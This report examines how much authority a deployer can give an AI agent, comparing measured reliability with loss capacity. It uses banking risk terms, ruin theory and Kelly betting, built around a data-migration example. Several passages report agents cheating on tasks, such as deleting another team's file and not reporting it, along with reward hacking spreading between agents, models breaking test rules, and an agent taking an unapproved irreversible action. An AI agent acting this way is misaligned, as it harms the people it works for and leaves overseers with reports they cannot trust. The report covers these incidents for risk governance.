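# Sizing an AI agent's authority to the losses its deployer can absorb

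## Delegated authority, loss capacity and ruin

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with effects outside itself, such as making a payment, changing a database record or sending a message to a customer. Its deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work and gives it access to accounts, files and systems. Every deployer has to decide how much the agent may do without asking. The deployer can base that decision on how reliable the agent has proved, or on the largest loss the deployer could absorb and still keep operating. These two approaches can give very different limits for the same agent, and comparing them requires terms from computing, banking and insurance.

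### Agents, deployers and authority

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes a typical agent as a language model that plans and decides, together with written instructions, a memory, and tools, which are software connections that let the model write to a file, run a transaction or operate a device. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act. Tools distinguish an agent from a chatbot. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad financial advice, but an agent with access to the bank account may already have moved the money.

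Some legal and technical writing defines "deployer" more narrowly than this report does. The European Union's AI Act, in *Article 3* as published by the European Commission, excludes anyone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses the word only for the company that builds and runs the system around a model, and calls the person who sets the system a goal the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer, the company running the assistant, the airline and the user could each have prevented this, but the user delegated the purchasing authority and lost the price of the ticket. For the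 purpose of sizing authority, that user is a deployer, as is a bank or a two-person web shop that lets an agent into its systems.

Delegated authority is the set of actions an agent can take without a human approving each one. A deployer can widen or narrow it by changing the agent's tools and permissions, for instance by letting the agent read a customer database but not alter it. The deployer can also change which actions need human approval. In IMDA's example, an agent works by itself but must ask before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount.

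Capability is what the agent does well, though IMDA also uses "capabilities" to mean the range of actions open to an agent. The usual evidence for capability is measured reliability, the agent's rate of success or failure on tests or past work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user, treats independence as a design choice separate from skill. An agent with excellent test scores may still have to consult its user before every step, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised. Anthropic's usage data show that more experienced users give the agent more authority. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, new users let the agent work without approving its actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions of experience. Part of the difference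 may only be that experienced users have had more time to change the default setting.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that, for an organisation, autonomy is "better treated as a budgeted privilege" than as a level of capability, because each task an agent takes on uses up money, tolerance for risk and staff attention. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) argues that capability and access permission together do not justify authority. Many trusted employees have the technical means to do great damage. Supervision, professional duty and the fear of dismissal make that risk tolerable, but an agent has no career to lose. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent evaluated by its owner under ordinary market conditions. A severe disruption leaves the model, its tools and its credentials unchanged but removes the grounds for letting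 it trade alone. The owner might then limit it to smaller positions or to recommendations.

### Actions that nobody can take back

The harm an agent can do depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse its actions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, classify drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible. They classify sending the email, deleting the database and executing a financial trade as irreversible, and want stricter controls on irreversible actions.

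The line between reversible and irreversible actions can be clear inside a database. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, counts an update as reversible if the old value is recoverable, and a command that drops a whole table as irreversible. Chen puts any action that binds an outsider in a separate class, because a deployer cannot cancel an obligation to someone else unilaterally. Chen also names a safe default for each class of risky action, which is a less committing action that the system takes when it refuses the intended one. For example, the system drafts a large refund and holds it for a human signature, or logs that the agent proposed deleting a table instead of deleting it.

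Reversibility is often a matter of degree. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, measures it by the loss that remains after every available refund, repair and cancellation. A cancelled draft order, a completed supplier order and a signed long-term contract can have the same price but leave very different losses. In Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, the buyer recovers three quarters of an order's value on average, so a mistaken order for 20,000 dollars causes a lasting loss of about 5,000 dollars.

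Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls, each one a single use of a tool by an agent, and found that 0.8 percent looked irreversible and 73 percent seemed to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified the calls from a limited view of each customer's system. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would still take eight irreversible actions daily. These actions can also look minor. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while doing what its user had asked. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment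 over efficiency gains", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

### Loss capacity and risk appetite

Loss capacity is the largest loss a deployer can take and still operate. Banks use a similar concept called risk capacity. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, wrote its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) mainly for the largest banks. The *Principles* define risk capacity as "the maximum level of risk the financial institution can assume" with its current resources before it breaches constraints such as capital and liquidity requirements, the limits of its own systems and expertise, and its obligations to depositors, customers and others. They define risk appetite as the level and types of risk that an institution is "willing to assume within its risk capacity" to pursue its business plan.

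Capacity is a fact about resources and obligations, while appetite is a decision. A shop owner who could lose 60,000 dollars and stay open may choose to risk only 10,000 on an agent. The owner can revise that appetite overnight, but capacity changes only when the shop's cash, credit or commitments change. An appetite of 100,000 dollars would be an error by the Financial Stability Board's definition, because appetite has to fit within capacity. Under the bank version, a firm can also run out of capacity before it runs out of assets, as when it still owns valuable equipment but cannot make payroll on Friday.

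The Financial Stability Board also uses the term "risk limits" for the figures that divide an institution's total risk appetite among its business lines. The counterpart for an agent is a loss budget, a fixed amount of possible loss that its actions may use up before it must stop or ask. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a cap on each action for customer-facing agents, which applies however confident the agent is. It adds a cap on the total because many small permitted actions can add up to a large loss.

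### One agent, two deployers

Suppose an agent moves customers' data from an old computer system to a new one. It does 200 of these migrations a year and saves its deployer $400 on each. One migration in 2,000 goes wrong beyond repair and costs the deployer $100,000. Two deployers use this agent for the same work. The small one has a loss capacity of $60,000 and the large one $60 million.

Expected loss is the average loss, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. Each migration carries a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing 100,000 dollars, so its expected loss is 50 dollars. Since each migration saves 400 dollars, the expected net gain is 350 dollars per migration, or 70,000 dollars for a year's work. This calculation doesn't include loss capacity, so the result is the same for both deployers. The AI Act's definition of risk, the probability of harm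 combined with its severity, also leaves out the means of whoever bears the harm.

A tail loss is a rare loss far larger than the typical one. The typical migration loses nothing, but the tail loss is 100,000 dollars. That equals the savings from 250 successful migrations, which is more migrations than the agent does in a year.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated worst share of cases. If one of 2,000 migrations fails and costs 100,000 dollars, and the rest cost nothing, the worst 5 percent are the failure and 99 migrations without losses, so the expected shortfall at 5 percent is 1,000 dollars. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, argued for this measure over value at risk, then the standard in banking. Value at risk is the smallest loss among the same worst cases. Here it is zero, and it would still be zero if the failure cost a billion dollars.

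The exact definition of expected shortfall matters when losses are all-or-nothing. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology* defines it as the average of all losses exceeding the value at risk. Read literally, this includes only the failed migration and gives 100,000 dollars. Averaging every case at least as bad as the value at risk includes all 2,000 and gives 50 dollars. Acerbi and Tasche's rule, which ranks the cases and averages the worst 5 percent, avoids both results. The unit of time must also be stated. If each case is a whole year, every year in the worst 5 percent contains at least one failure and a few contain more, so the expected shortfall is about 110,000 dollars.

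Ruin is a loss, or run of losses, that exhausts loss capacity and ends the deployer's activity. A single failed migration ruins the small deployer. It survives a year only if all 200 migrations succeed, which has a probability of 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 90.5 percent, so its chance of ruin is about 9.5 percent. Over five years and 1,000 migrations, the chance of ruin rises to about 39 percent. The large deployer would survive even if all 200 migrations in a year failed, which would cost it 20 million dollars.

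| | Small deployer | Large deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss capacity | 60,000 dollars | 60 million dollars |
| Expected net gain, full year of work | 70,000 dollars | 70,000 dollars |
| Failures that bring ruin | 1 | 600 |
| Chance of ruin in one year | about 9.5% | none |
| Chance of ruin over five years | about 39% | practically none |

These figures assume that the small deployer pays out its gains as they come, so that its reserve never grows. If it kept them, the reserve would pass 100,000 dollars soon after the hundredth clean migration, about half a year in, and the deployer could then absorb one failure. It would still run a risk of nearly 5 percent before getting there. (What share of a growing reserve to put at risk is the subject of Kelly betting, a branch of the mathematics of gambling and investment.)

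The five-year figures also assume that failures are independent. Losses are correlated when a shared cause affects many tasks or many deployers at once. Mohammadi gives the example of a firm with fifty purchasing agents, each capped at 50,000 dollars an order. They all react to the same price alert and together commit more than a million dollars on a day when the firm can tolerate only 250,000. In the migration example, one faulty software update could spoil dozens of migrations in a night.

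The small deployer also cannot pay the whole 100,000 dollars. If the failure destroys customers' data and they sue, the customers still bear at least 40,000 dollars of the harm. Lawyers and economists call such a deployer judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes, so the threat of liability only partly deters it.

There are four views on what the two deployers should do. The first is that both should give the agent the same authority, because its measured reliability is the same. The second is that each should let the agent risk only losses that the deployer can survive, so the small deployer could not let it run these migrations without approval. The third is that the small deployer should insure the loss, and the fourth is that the agent's authority should depend on the harm a failure would do to other people. The disagreement is about whether anyone can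 estimate the worst losses, whether small deployers are more exposed, and whether limits on an agent work in practice.

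## The case for granting authority by measured reliability

People usually earn authority by doing good work. A firm lets a new bookkeeper enter invoices, then pay small ones, and after a year without serious mistakes may hand over the whole payroll. By the same reasoning, a deployer could measure how often an AI agent fails at a task and stop requiring approval once the failure rate is low enough, regardless of the deployer's own finances.

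### The expected-value rule

"Low enough" has an exact meaning for a deployer that cares only about average results. Let p be the probability that the agent fails, G the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure. The average result of letting the agent act is (1 − p) × G − p × L, which is above zero when

p < G / (G + L)

In the migration example, G is 400 dollars and L is 100,000 dollars, so the threshold is 400 / 100,400, or about 1 in 250. The agent's failure rate of 1 in 2,000 is an eighth of what the rule allows. (The formula assumes that a failed migration saves nothing. If the deployer saves the 400 dollars either way, the threshold is exactly 1 in 250.)

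The threshold depends on the stakes. If an agent saves 2 dollars by answering a routine email well and loses 20 dollars by answering it badly, the rule allows one failure in 11. If a failed migration cost 10 million dollars, the rule would allow only about one in 25,000, and the same agent would need approval.

People also make mistakes, which strengthens the case for delegating. Suppose the technician who now does the migrations ruins one in 1,000. The deployer already bears an expected loss of 100 dollars per migration, and the agent would halve that loss while saving 400 dollars in labour. A deployer that refused the agent on safety grounds would suffer twice as many failures. Even if the technician never failed, the small deployer would give up 70,000 dollars a year by keeping the agent off this work, which is more than its loss capacity of 60,000 dollars.

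### Why a large deployer can go by the average

The rule treats a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing 100,000 dollars as no worse than a certain loss of 50 dollars. Economists call this risk neutrality. Few people feel that way about their own money, but it makes sense for an organisation that repeats the gamble many times. A company that runs 20,000 migrations a year should expect about ten failures, which would cost about 1 million dollars against savings of 8 million. It would need about 80 failures in a year to lose money, which practically never happens if the failures are independent.

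Wide ownership is another reason for risk neutrality. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that when taxpayers share the results of a public project, the government should judge it by its expected return and ignore the risk. The amount a person would pay to avoid a small gamble grows roughly with the square of the stake. If n people share a gamble equally, each holds 1/n of the stake and would pay about 1/n² as much to avoid it as a sole owner would. Together they would pay about 1/n as much, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

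For example, an owner with 1 million dollars who bears a year of migrations alone would pay about 500 dollars above the expected loss of 10,000 dollars to be rid of the risk. This figure uses a common assumption about risk aversion, logarithmic utility, in which losing a tenth of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. If 1,000 such owners shared the migrations, together they would pay about 50 cents above the expected loss.

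Arrow and Lind's result depends on two conditions. Each person's share of the project must be negligible next to their income, and the project's results must be independent of the rest of that income. A shop with two owners doesn't meet the first condition because each owner's share is too large. A listed company with many small shareholders may meet it, but Arrow and Lind doubted that companies would ignore risk, partly because managers' careers depend on the firm's results. The second condition fails if one faulty model update spoils migrations at hundreds of companies in the same week, because a shareholder who owns a little of each loses on all of them at once. The loss must also be divisible. Having more shareholders reduces each one's share of a repair bill, but it doesn't help a customer whose records the agent has destroyed.

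### How much reliability differs between models

Measuring agents' reliability is useful because their failure rates differ. The differences are very large in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

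| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The expected-value rule converts these rates into limits on how much the average cheat can cost before delegation loses money. Suppose a task brings in 400 dollars when the agent does it honestly and nothing when it cheats. With a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, delegation pays as long as the average cheat costs less than 49,600 dollars. At 62.8 percent, the limit is about 237 dollars. The table also supports the claim that reliability improves, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5.

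The rates are imprecise, so small gaps between models may not reflect real differences. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The ranking also depends on the hazard. The newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A deployer might reasonably choose one model for an agent that reads email from strangers and another for an agent that works on internal files.

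A rate can also change sharply with the agent's surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A deployer that plans to run fifty agents together therefore cannot rely on a rate measured by testing one alone.

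### Authority earned by track record

Deployers who go by reliability tend to extend authority in steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, while a consultant only gives advice and feedback as the agent works. The paper recommends the operator level for high-stakes work in which an agent's errors would be especially harmful. An excellent record would therefore not be enough by itself to move an agent to a more autonomous level.

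Users of Claude Code already behave roughly as this view recommends, letting the agent run without approvals more often as they gain experience. They also interrupt it more often, with the rate rising from 5 percent to about 9 percent, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki with notes on Anthropic's 2026 study. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt when something looks unusual. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving every step.

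Anthropic concluded that the freedom users give its models "lags behind what they can handle". The usage data can't establish that, because they measure how much users trusted the agent, not whether that trust was justified. Users who suffered a serious loss early may also have stopped using the product, which would leave them out of the group with 750 sessions.

Anthropic has since acted on its own measurements. In August 2026 it made auto mode, a setting that lets the agent work for longer without interruption, the default on several Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested, though Anthropic chose those measures for its own product. Users had been approving 97 percent of permission prompts, which suggests that many approved out of habit, although most prompts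 probably concerned safe, routine commands. The change still illustrates the practical argument from reliability, which is that removing human review does little harm if that review catches few problems.

Banks need a more formal basis for granting authority than a user's growing confidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each agent a bank deploys. (Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator.) Each profile contains one testable claim that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. The bank can base the claim on its own documents, test it in its own systems, or have an independent assessor run the tests.

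The autonomy levels run from T0, at which the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, at which it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its bounds. At T2 a person approves every material action, but a bank can't claim T2 just by switching on an approval screen. If the logs show reviewers accepting everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as T3, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when uncertain. Claude Code's reviewers might also be approving by reflex, since they accept 97 percent of requests. Hsu and colleagues also think a well-built T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention.

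In both worked examples, a profile expires after one month, or sooner if the bank makes a material change to the model, the tools or the controls. This makes it hard for an agent to earn authority over time. Better models are one of the main reasons to extend authority, but a new model has no track record in the deployer's own systems. An agent that does 200 migrations a year completes about 17 in a month, and it takes hundreds of runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 250. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from tests. The proposal is a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues list as an open question which of its measures best predict real incidents.

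US bank supervisors have no equivalent standard for agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which three federal regulators issued in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers statistical and quantitative models, including AI models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents remain subject to banks' general risk management, and that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

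For the models it covers, SR 26-2 relies heavily on measured performance. Banks generally validate a model before first use, compare its outputs with what happened, and may limit its use if they have to start before validation is complete. How rigorous the checks should be depends on the model's purpose and on the bank's exposure to it, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. The Federal Reserve text also states that "a similar model at two different banking organizations may present different risks", which is hard to reconcile with a rule based only on the model's accuracy.

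### Values, accuracy and reach

The expected-value rule takes an agent's failure rate as given. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines the factors behind that rate. Its theory of delegation weighs how closely the agent's values match the delegator's, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and the range of decisions and actions open to the agent (its "reach").

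Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person can rationally trust an agent with every possible decision only if, on learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the person would come to share its preferences between any two actions. Hardly anyone could say that of an employee, let alone of an AI agent.

Delegating one kind of decision takes much less. In one of their examples, a person thinks rain is 50 percent likely and will soon be offered a bet on it at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent's forecasts are far too cautious, putting the chance of rain at 60 percent when rain is certain and at 40 percent when there will be none. She thinks both probabilities are wrong, but whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the agent decide.

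Herrmann and colleagues judge whether to delegate in a particular context by adding up the average loss from mistakes, counting both the bad gambles accepted and the good ones refused. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The average is 2, so she always opens it, and her mistakes lose her 1.67 on average. Bob has better information, because he can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing. But his aims differ from hers, because his own payoff is Alice's with either 4 added or 3 subtracted at random. If Bob decided, his mistakes would lose Alice 1.75 on average, slightly more than her own, so she should keep the decision.

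Greater reach can instead favor delegation. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob has access to Alice's three boxes and two more that always pay. Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.90, so she should delegate even if Bob charges her 1 for each box. Greater reach can also make outcomes much worse if it adds worse options. The power to delete old records lets the migration agent finish the job, but it may also make the 100,000-dollar failure possible.

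When the agent and the person face different sets of decisions, Herrmann and colleagues subtract the gains secured from the cost of mistakes to get a net score. A refused good gamble counts twice, once as a mistake and once as a missing gain, while an accepted loss counts once. This favours agents that act, which is awkward for a deployer worried about rare, large losses. In the box examples, every unit of money has equal value, but the wider theory lets people value outcomes as they like. A deployer that would have to close after losing 100,000 dollars could therefore give that loss far more weight than its dollar amount.

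### The size of a failure

The main objection to granting authority by reliability is that a success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks and loses 500 dollars per failure costs its deployer an average of 5 dollars per task. The migration agent fails a twentieth as often but costs an average of 50 dollars per task, so ranking the two by success rate puts the more expensive one first.

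Real failures vary widely in severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7 percent of them as negligible, 38.1 percent as minor, 17.1 percent as significant and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about serious failures than trivial ones, so the true share of severe cases could be much lower. But a plain failure count would give each of the 121 severe incidents the same weight as each of the 1,468 negligible ones.

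Failures can also grow larger while their rate stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute studied how often models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. It used an automated monitor to review their reasoning and actions, and it treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat at the same rate. In the expected-value rule, L would then rise while p stayed the same, so an agent that had qualified for authority could stop qualifying without failing more often.

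Defenders of the reliability view can reasonably reply that a deployer need not use a single success rate. It can measure each class of action separately and weight failures by the losses they cause. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to reverse, from reading records to moving funds and creating other agents. They want test reports to include the frequency and severity of errors.

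Suppose the migration agent also makes a formatting error in one migration out of 50, which costs 20 dollars to fix, and that the unrecoverable failures all come from deleting the old records too early. Formatting errors are forty times as common as bad deletions, but they cost an average of 40 cents per migration, while bad deletions cost 50 dollars. The deployer should let the agent copy records freely and check its deletions carefully. A human check that caught every bad deletion would be worth up to 50 dollars per migration, and one that caught half would be worth up to 25.

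This answers much of the objection, provided the deployer knows roughly how large a loss the worst failure in each class would cause and how often it happens. Hsu and colleagues' profiles use floors as well as averages. A floor is a condition that an agent has to meet whatever its other results. In their example of a coding agent, one floor is that it attempts no catastrophic action during the test run, however good its code is. A strict expected-value rule can't include such a condition, because under that rule any loss is acceptable if it is rare enough and the gains are large enough.

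Weighting by cost doesn't help the small deployer in the migration example much either. Suppose its owners value the business at 500,000 dollars and count its closure as part of the loss. A failed migration then costs them 560,000 dollars, including the 60,000 dollars they can pay. At one failure in 2,000, the expected loss is 280 dollars per migration, which is less than the 400 dollars saved. Under this rule, the owners would delegate fully. They would gain about 120 dollars per migration on average but face a 9.5 percent risk each year of losing the business.

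## The case for limiting authority to survivable losses

A deployer gains from an agent only while the deployer stays in business. The small deployer in the migration example closes after its first failed migration. It plans 2,000 migrations over ten years but completes about 1,264 on average before one fails or the ten years end. The large deployer completes nearly all 2,000. The same agent therefore saves the small deployer over a third less than the large one, even before counting the cost of closing the business.

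On this view, a deployer should work out how large a loss it can survive and give the agent no authority to cause a larger one. The mathematics behind this view comes from gambling and insurance.

### Reserves and the chance of ruin

In 1656, Blaise Pascal gave Pierre de Fermat a problem about two gamblers with limited stakes, now called gambler's ruin. In one modern version, a gambler bets one dollar at a time against a casino with unlimited money. If the odds are even or worse, the gambler eventually goes broke, whatever the starting sum. If the odds are favourable, the chance of ever going broke is (p/q)ⁿ, where p is the chance of losing a round, q the chance of winning it and n the number of dollars at the start. A gambler who wins 51 percent of rounds has a 67 percent chance of going broke with 10 dollars and a chance of under 2 percent with 100 dollars. Average winnings per round are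 the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the reserve.

Insurers have a similar problem, except that their losses vary in size. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg began the theory in 1903, and Harald Cramér developed it in the 1930s. Pham (2008), in *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance*, sets out their model. An insurer starts with a reserve x and earns a steady income of c per year. Losses arrive at random, λ of them per year on average, and each has a random size Y. If income exceeds average losses, the chance that the reserve ever runs out is at most

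e^(−θx)

where θ is the positive solution of λ(E[e^(θY)] − 1) = cθ, and E stands for the average. Because the reserve is in the exponent, each extra dollar of reserve cuts the bound by the same percentage.

In the migration example, the small deployer saves 80,000 dollars a year and loses 100,000 dollars once in ten years on average. If it started with 60,000 dollars and kept all its savings as a reserve, its chance of ever being ruined would be at most about 14 percent. This bound is loose, since the exact figure in this simple case is 5.7 percent. Starting with 160,000 dollars would lower the bound to 0.5 percent.

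Pham shows that ruin is certain if income only matches average losses. A deployer that pays out all its savings to its owners, as the small one does, has no income left to rebuild the reserve, so it too is certain to be ruined eventually, after ten years on average.

### Fewer failures or smaller ones

The small deployer could reduce its 9.5 percent yearly risk of ruin by finding a more accurate agent or by limiting how much each failure can cost. If a better agent failed a tenth as often, once in 20,000 migrations, one failure would still close the business, so the yearly risk would fall roughly in proportion, to about 1 percent.

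Suppose the deployer keeps the original agent but caps each loss at 20,000 dollars. Three failures in a year would then use up the 60,000-dollar reserve. With 200 migrations and a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, the chance of three or more failures is about 0.015 percent, or 1 in 6,600. To get the same probability from accuracy alone, the deployer would need an agent that failed about once in 1.3 million migrations.

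| | Average net gain, full year of work | Chance of ruin in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 70,000 dollars | 9.5% |
| Failure rate cut tenfold | 79,000 dollars | 1.0% |
| Each loss capped at 20,000 dollars | 78,000 dollars, less the cost of the cap | 0.015% |
| Both | 79,800 dollars, less the cost of the cap | about 1 in 6 million |

Accuracy reduces the chance of each failure, while the cap increases the number of failures the deployer can survive. Three independent failures in one year are far less likely than one. The calculation assumes that the deployer starts each year with a full reserve. If it never replenished the reserve after a loss, its chance of ruin over five years would be about 1.4 percent with the cap and about 5 percent with the more accurate agent.

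The comparison also favors the cap in one respect, because the cap reduces the average loss as well, from 50 dollars per migration to 10. The deployer might enforce the cap by having the agent move a fifth of a customer's records at a time. If each batch were as likely to fail as a whole migration was, the agent would run 1,000 batches a year and the average loss would still be 50 dollars per migration. The yearly chance of at least three failures would then be 1.4 percent, which is much better than 9.5 percent but slightly worse than the more accurate agent's result.

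In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson explained that an insurance company's owners become safer when they divide the risk of the same ships among more people, as in Arrow and Lind's argument about taxpayers. Contrary to a common belief, insuring more ships doesn't make the company safer, because doubling the number of ships also doubles the range of possible losses. Likewise, the small deployer can't make its original agent safer by giving it more work. At 400 migrations a year instead of 200, the deployer's yearly chance of ruin would rise from 9.5 to 18 percent.

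A cap may be expensive. In this example it reduces average losses by 40 dollars per migration, so the deployer is no worse off on average if the cap costs that much or less. If the extra checks took 150 dollars of a technician's time per migration, the average net gain would fall from 70,000 dollars a year to 48,000. Some jobs may also be impossible to divide. If 50 of the 200 migrations had to go back to the technician for that reason, the deployer would forgo 20,000 dollars a year in savings. The tenfold improvement in accuracy might cost less than a cap if it only required switching to a newer model.

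### Very large losses and losses that arrive together

Lundberg's bound holds only if losses have light tails, meaning that the chance of a loss above a given size shrinks at least exponentially as the size grows. A loss that is always 100,000 dollars meets this condition, but the losses from an agent with open-ended access to a company's systems may not.

With heavy tails, no value of θ solves the equation. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the classical result that replaces the bound in most such cases. For a large reserve x, the chance of ruin is proportional to the chance of a loss exceeding z, added up over every z above x. If the chance of a loss exceeding z falls in proportion to 1/z², the chance of ruin falls only in proportion to 1/x, so doubling the reserve halves it. With light tails, doubling the reserve would square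 the bound, for instance from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

Heavy-tailed losses also change how ruin happens. It comes essentially from one enormous loss, which *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) calls the principle of a single big jump. An agent that fails a tenth as often is about a tenth as likely to cause that loss, but a bigger reserve gives little protection against it. This strengthens the case for caps, because a cap that holds makes the enormous loss impossible. Lundberg's bound then applies again, since a capped loss always has a light tail.

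That reasoning fails if many capped losses can happen at once. Klinge and Schmeck (2026), in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, study an insurer whose claims sometimes arrive in clusters, as when one hailstorm damages many cars. They hold expected total claims constant by making larger clusters rarer, and find that clustering always raises the probability of ruin. It can also turn light-tailed losses into heavy-tailed ones, in which case a larger reserve may help very little.

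For example, suppose each faulty software update spoiled three migrations, so that the agent's failures came three at a time but a third as often. The average yearly loss under the cap would still be 2,000 dollars. But a single faulty update would cost 60,000 dollars, and the yearly chance of ruin would be about 3.3 percent, over two hundred times the chance with independent failures. The deployer would therefore need to cap the total loss from each shared cause as well as the loss from each migration.

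### The Kelly fraction

A deployer can't work out how much authority to grant from ruin theory alone, because a deployer that cared only about avoiding ruin could turn the agent off. Pham calls minimising the probability of ruin "an extremely conservative criterion". If the insurer in the model can also buy shares, it best protects a large reserve by holding a fixed dollar amount of them, so a rich insurer would invest no more than a poor one.

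A formula from gambling balances growth against the danger of large losses. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers do. The wire is usually right but sometimes wrong, and the gambler can bet at even money. Betting everything each time maximises the expected amount of money, because an unbroken run of wins pays so much. But a gambler who keeps doing this goes broke with probability one.

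Kelly's gambler instead bets a fixed fraction f of his money each time. Each win multiplies his money by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. For a bet that pays b dollars for each dollar risked, a win multiplies it by 1 + bf. Over a long run, a share q of the bets win and a share p lose, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, approaches

G(f) = q ln(1 + bf) + p ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected logarithm of wealth after one bet, starting from one dollar. To find the best fraction, set the slope of G to zero:

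qb / (1 + bf) = p / (1 − f), which gives f = q − p/b

This value of f is the Kelly fraction. For an even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, it is 20 percent.

Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), proved that as the gambler's target sum grows, no materially different strategy reaches it sooner on average than Kelly's. He also proved that any strategy that stays materially different from Kelly's falls further behind it without limit as the bets continue. Breiman reported a finding by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage that even in a favourable game, a gambler who bets more than a critical fraction of their money each time will see it shrink towards zero.

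A migration is a bet that risks 100,000 dollars to gain 400, so b, the ratio of gain to loss, is 0.004. The Kelly fraction is the share of the deployer's reserve that it would let one failure destroy.

| Failure rate | Kelly fraction | Reserve for which 100,000 dollars is the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 87% | about 114,000 dollars |
| 1 in 400 | 37% | about 268,000 dollars |
| 1 in 250 | nothing | none |

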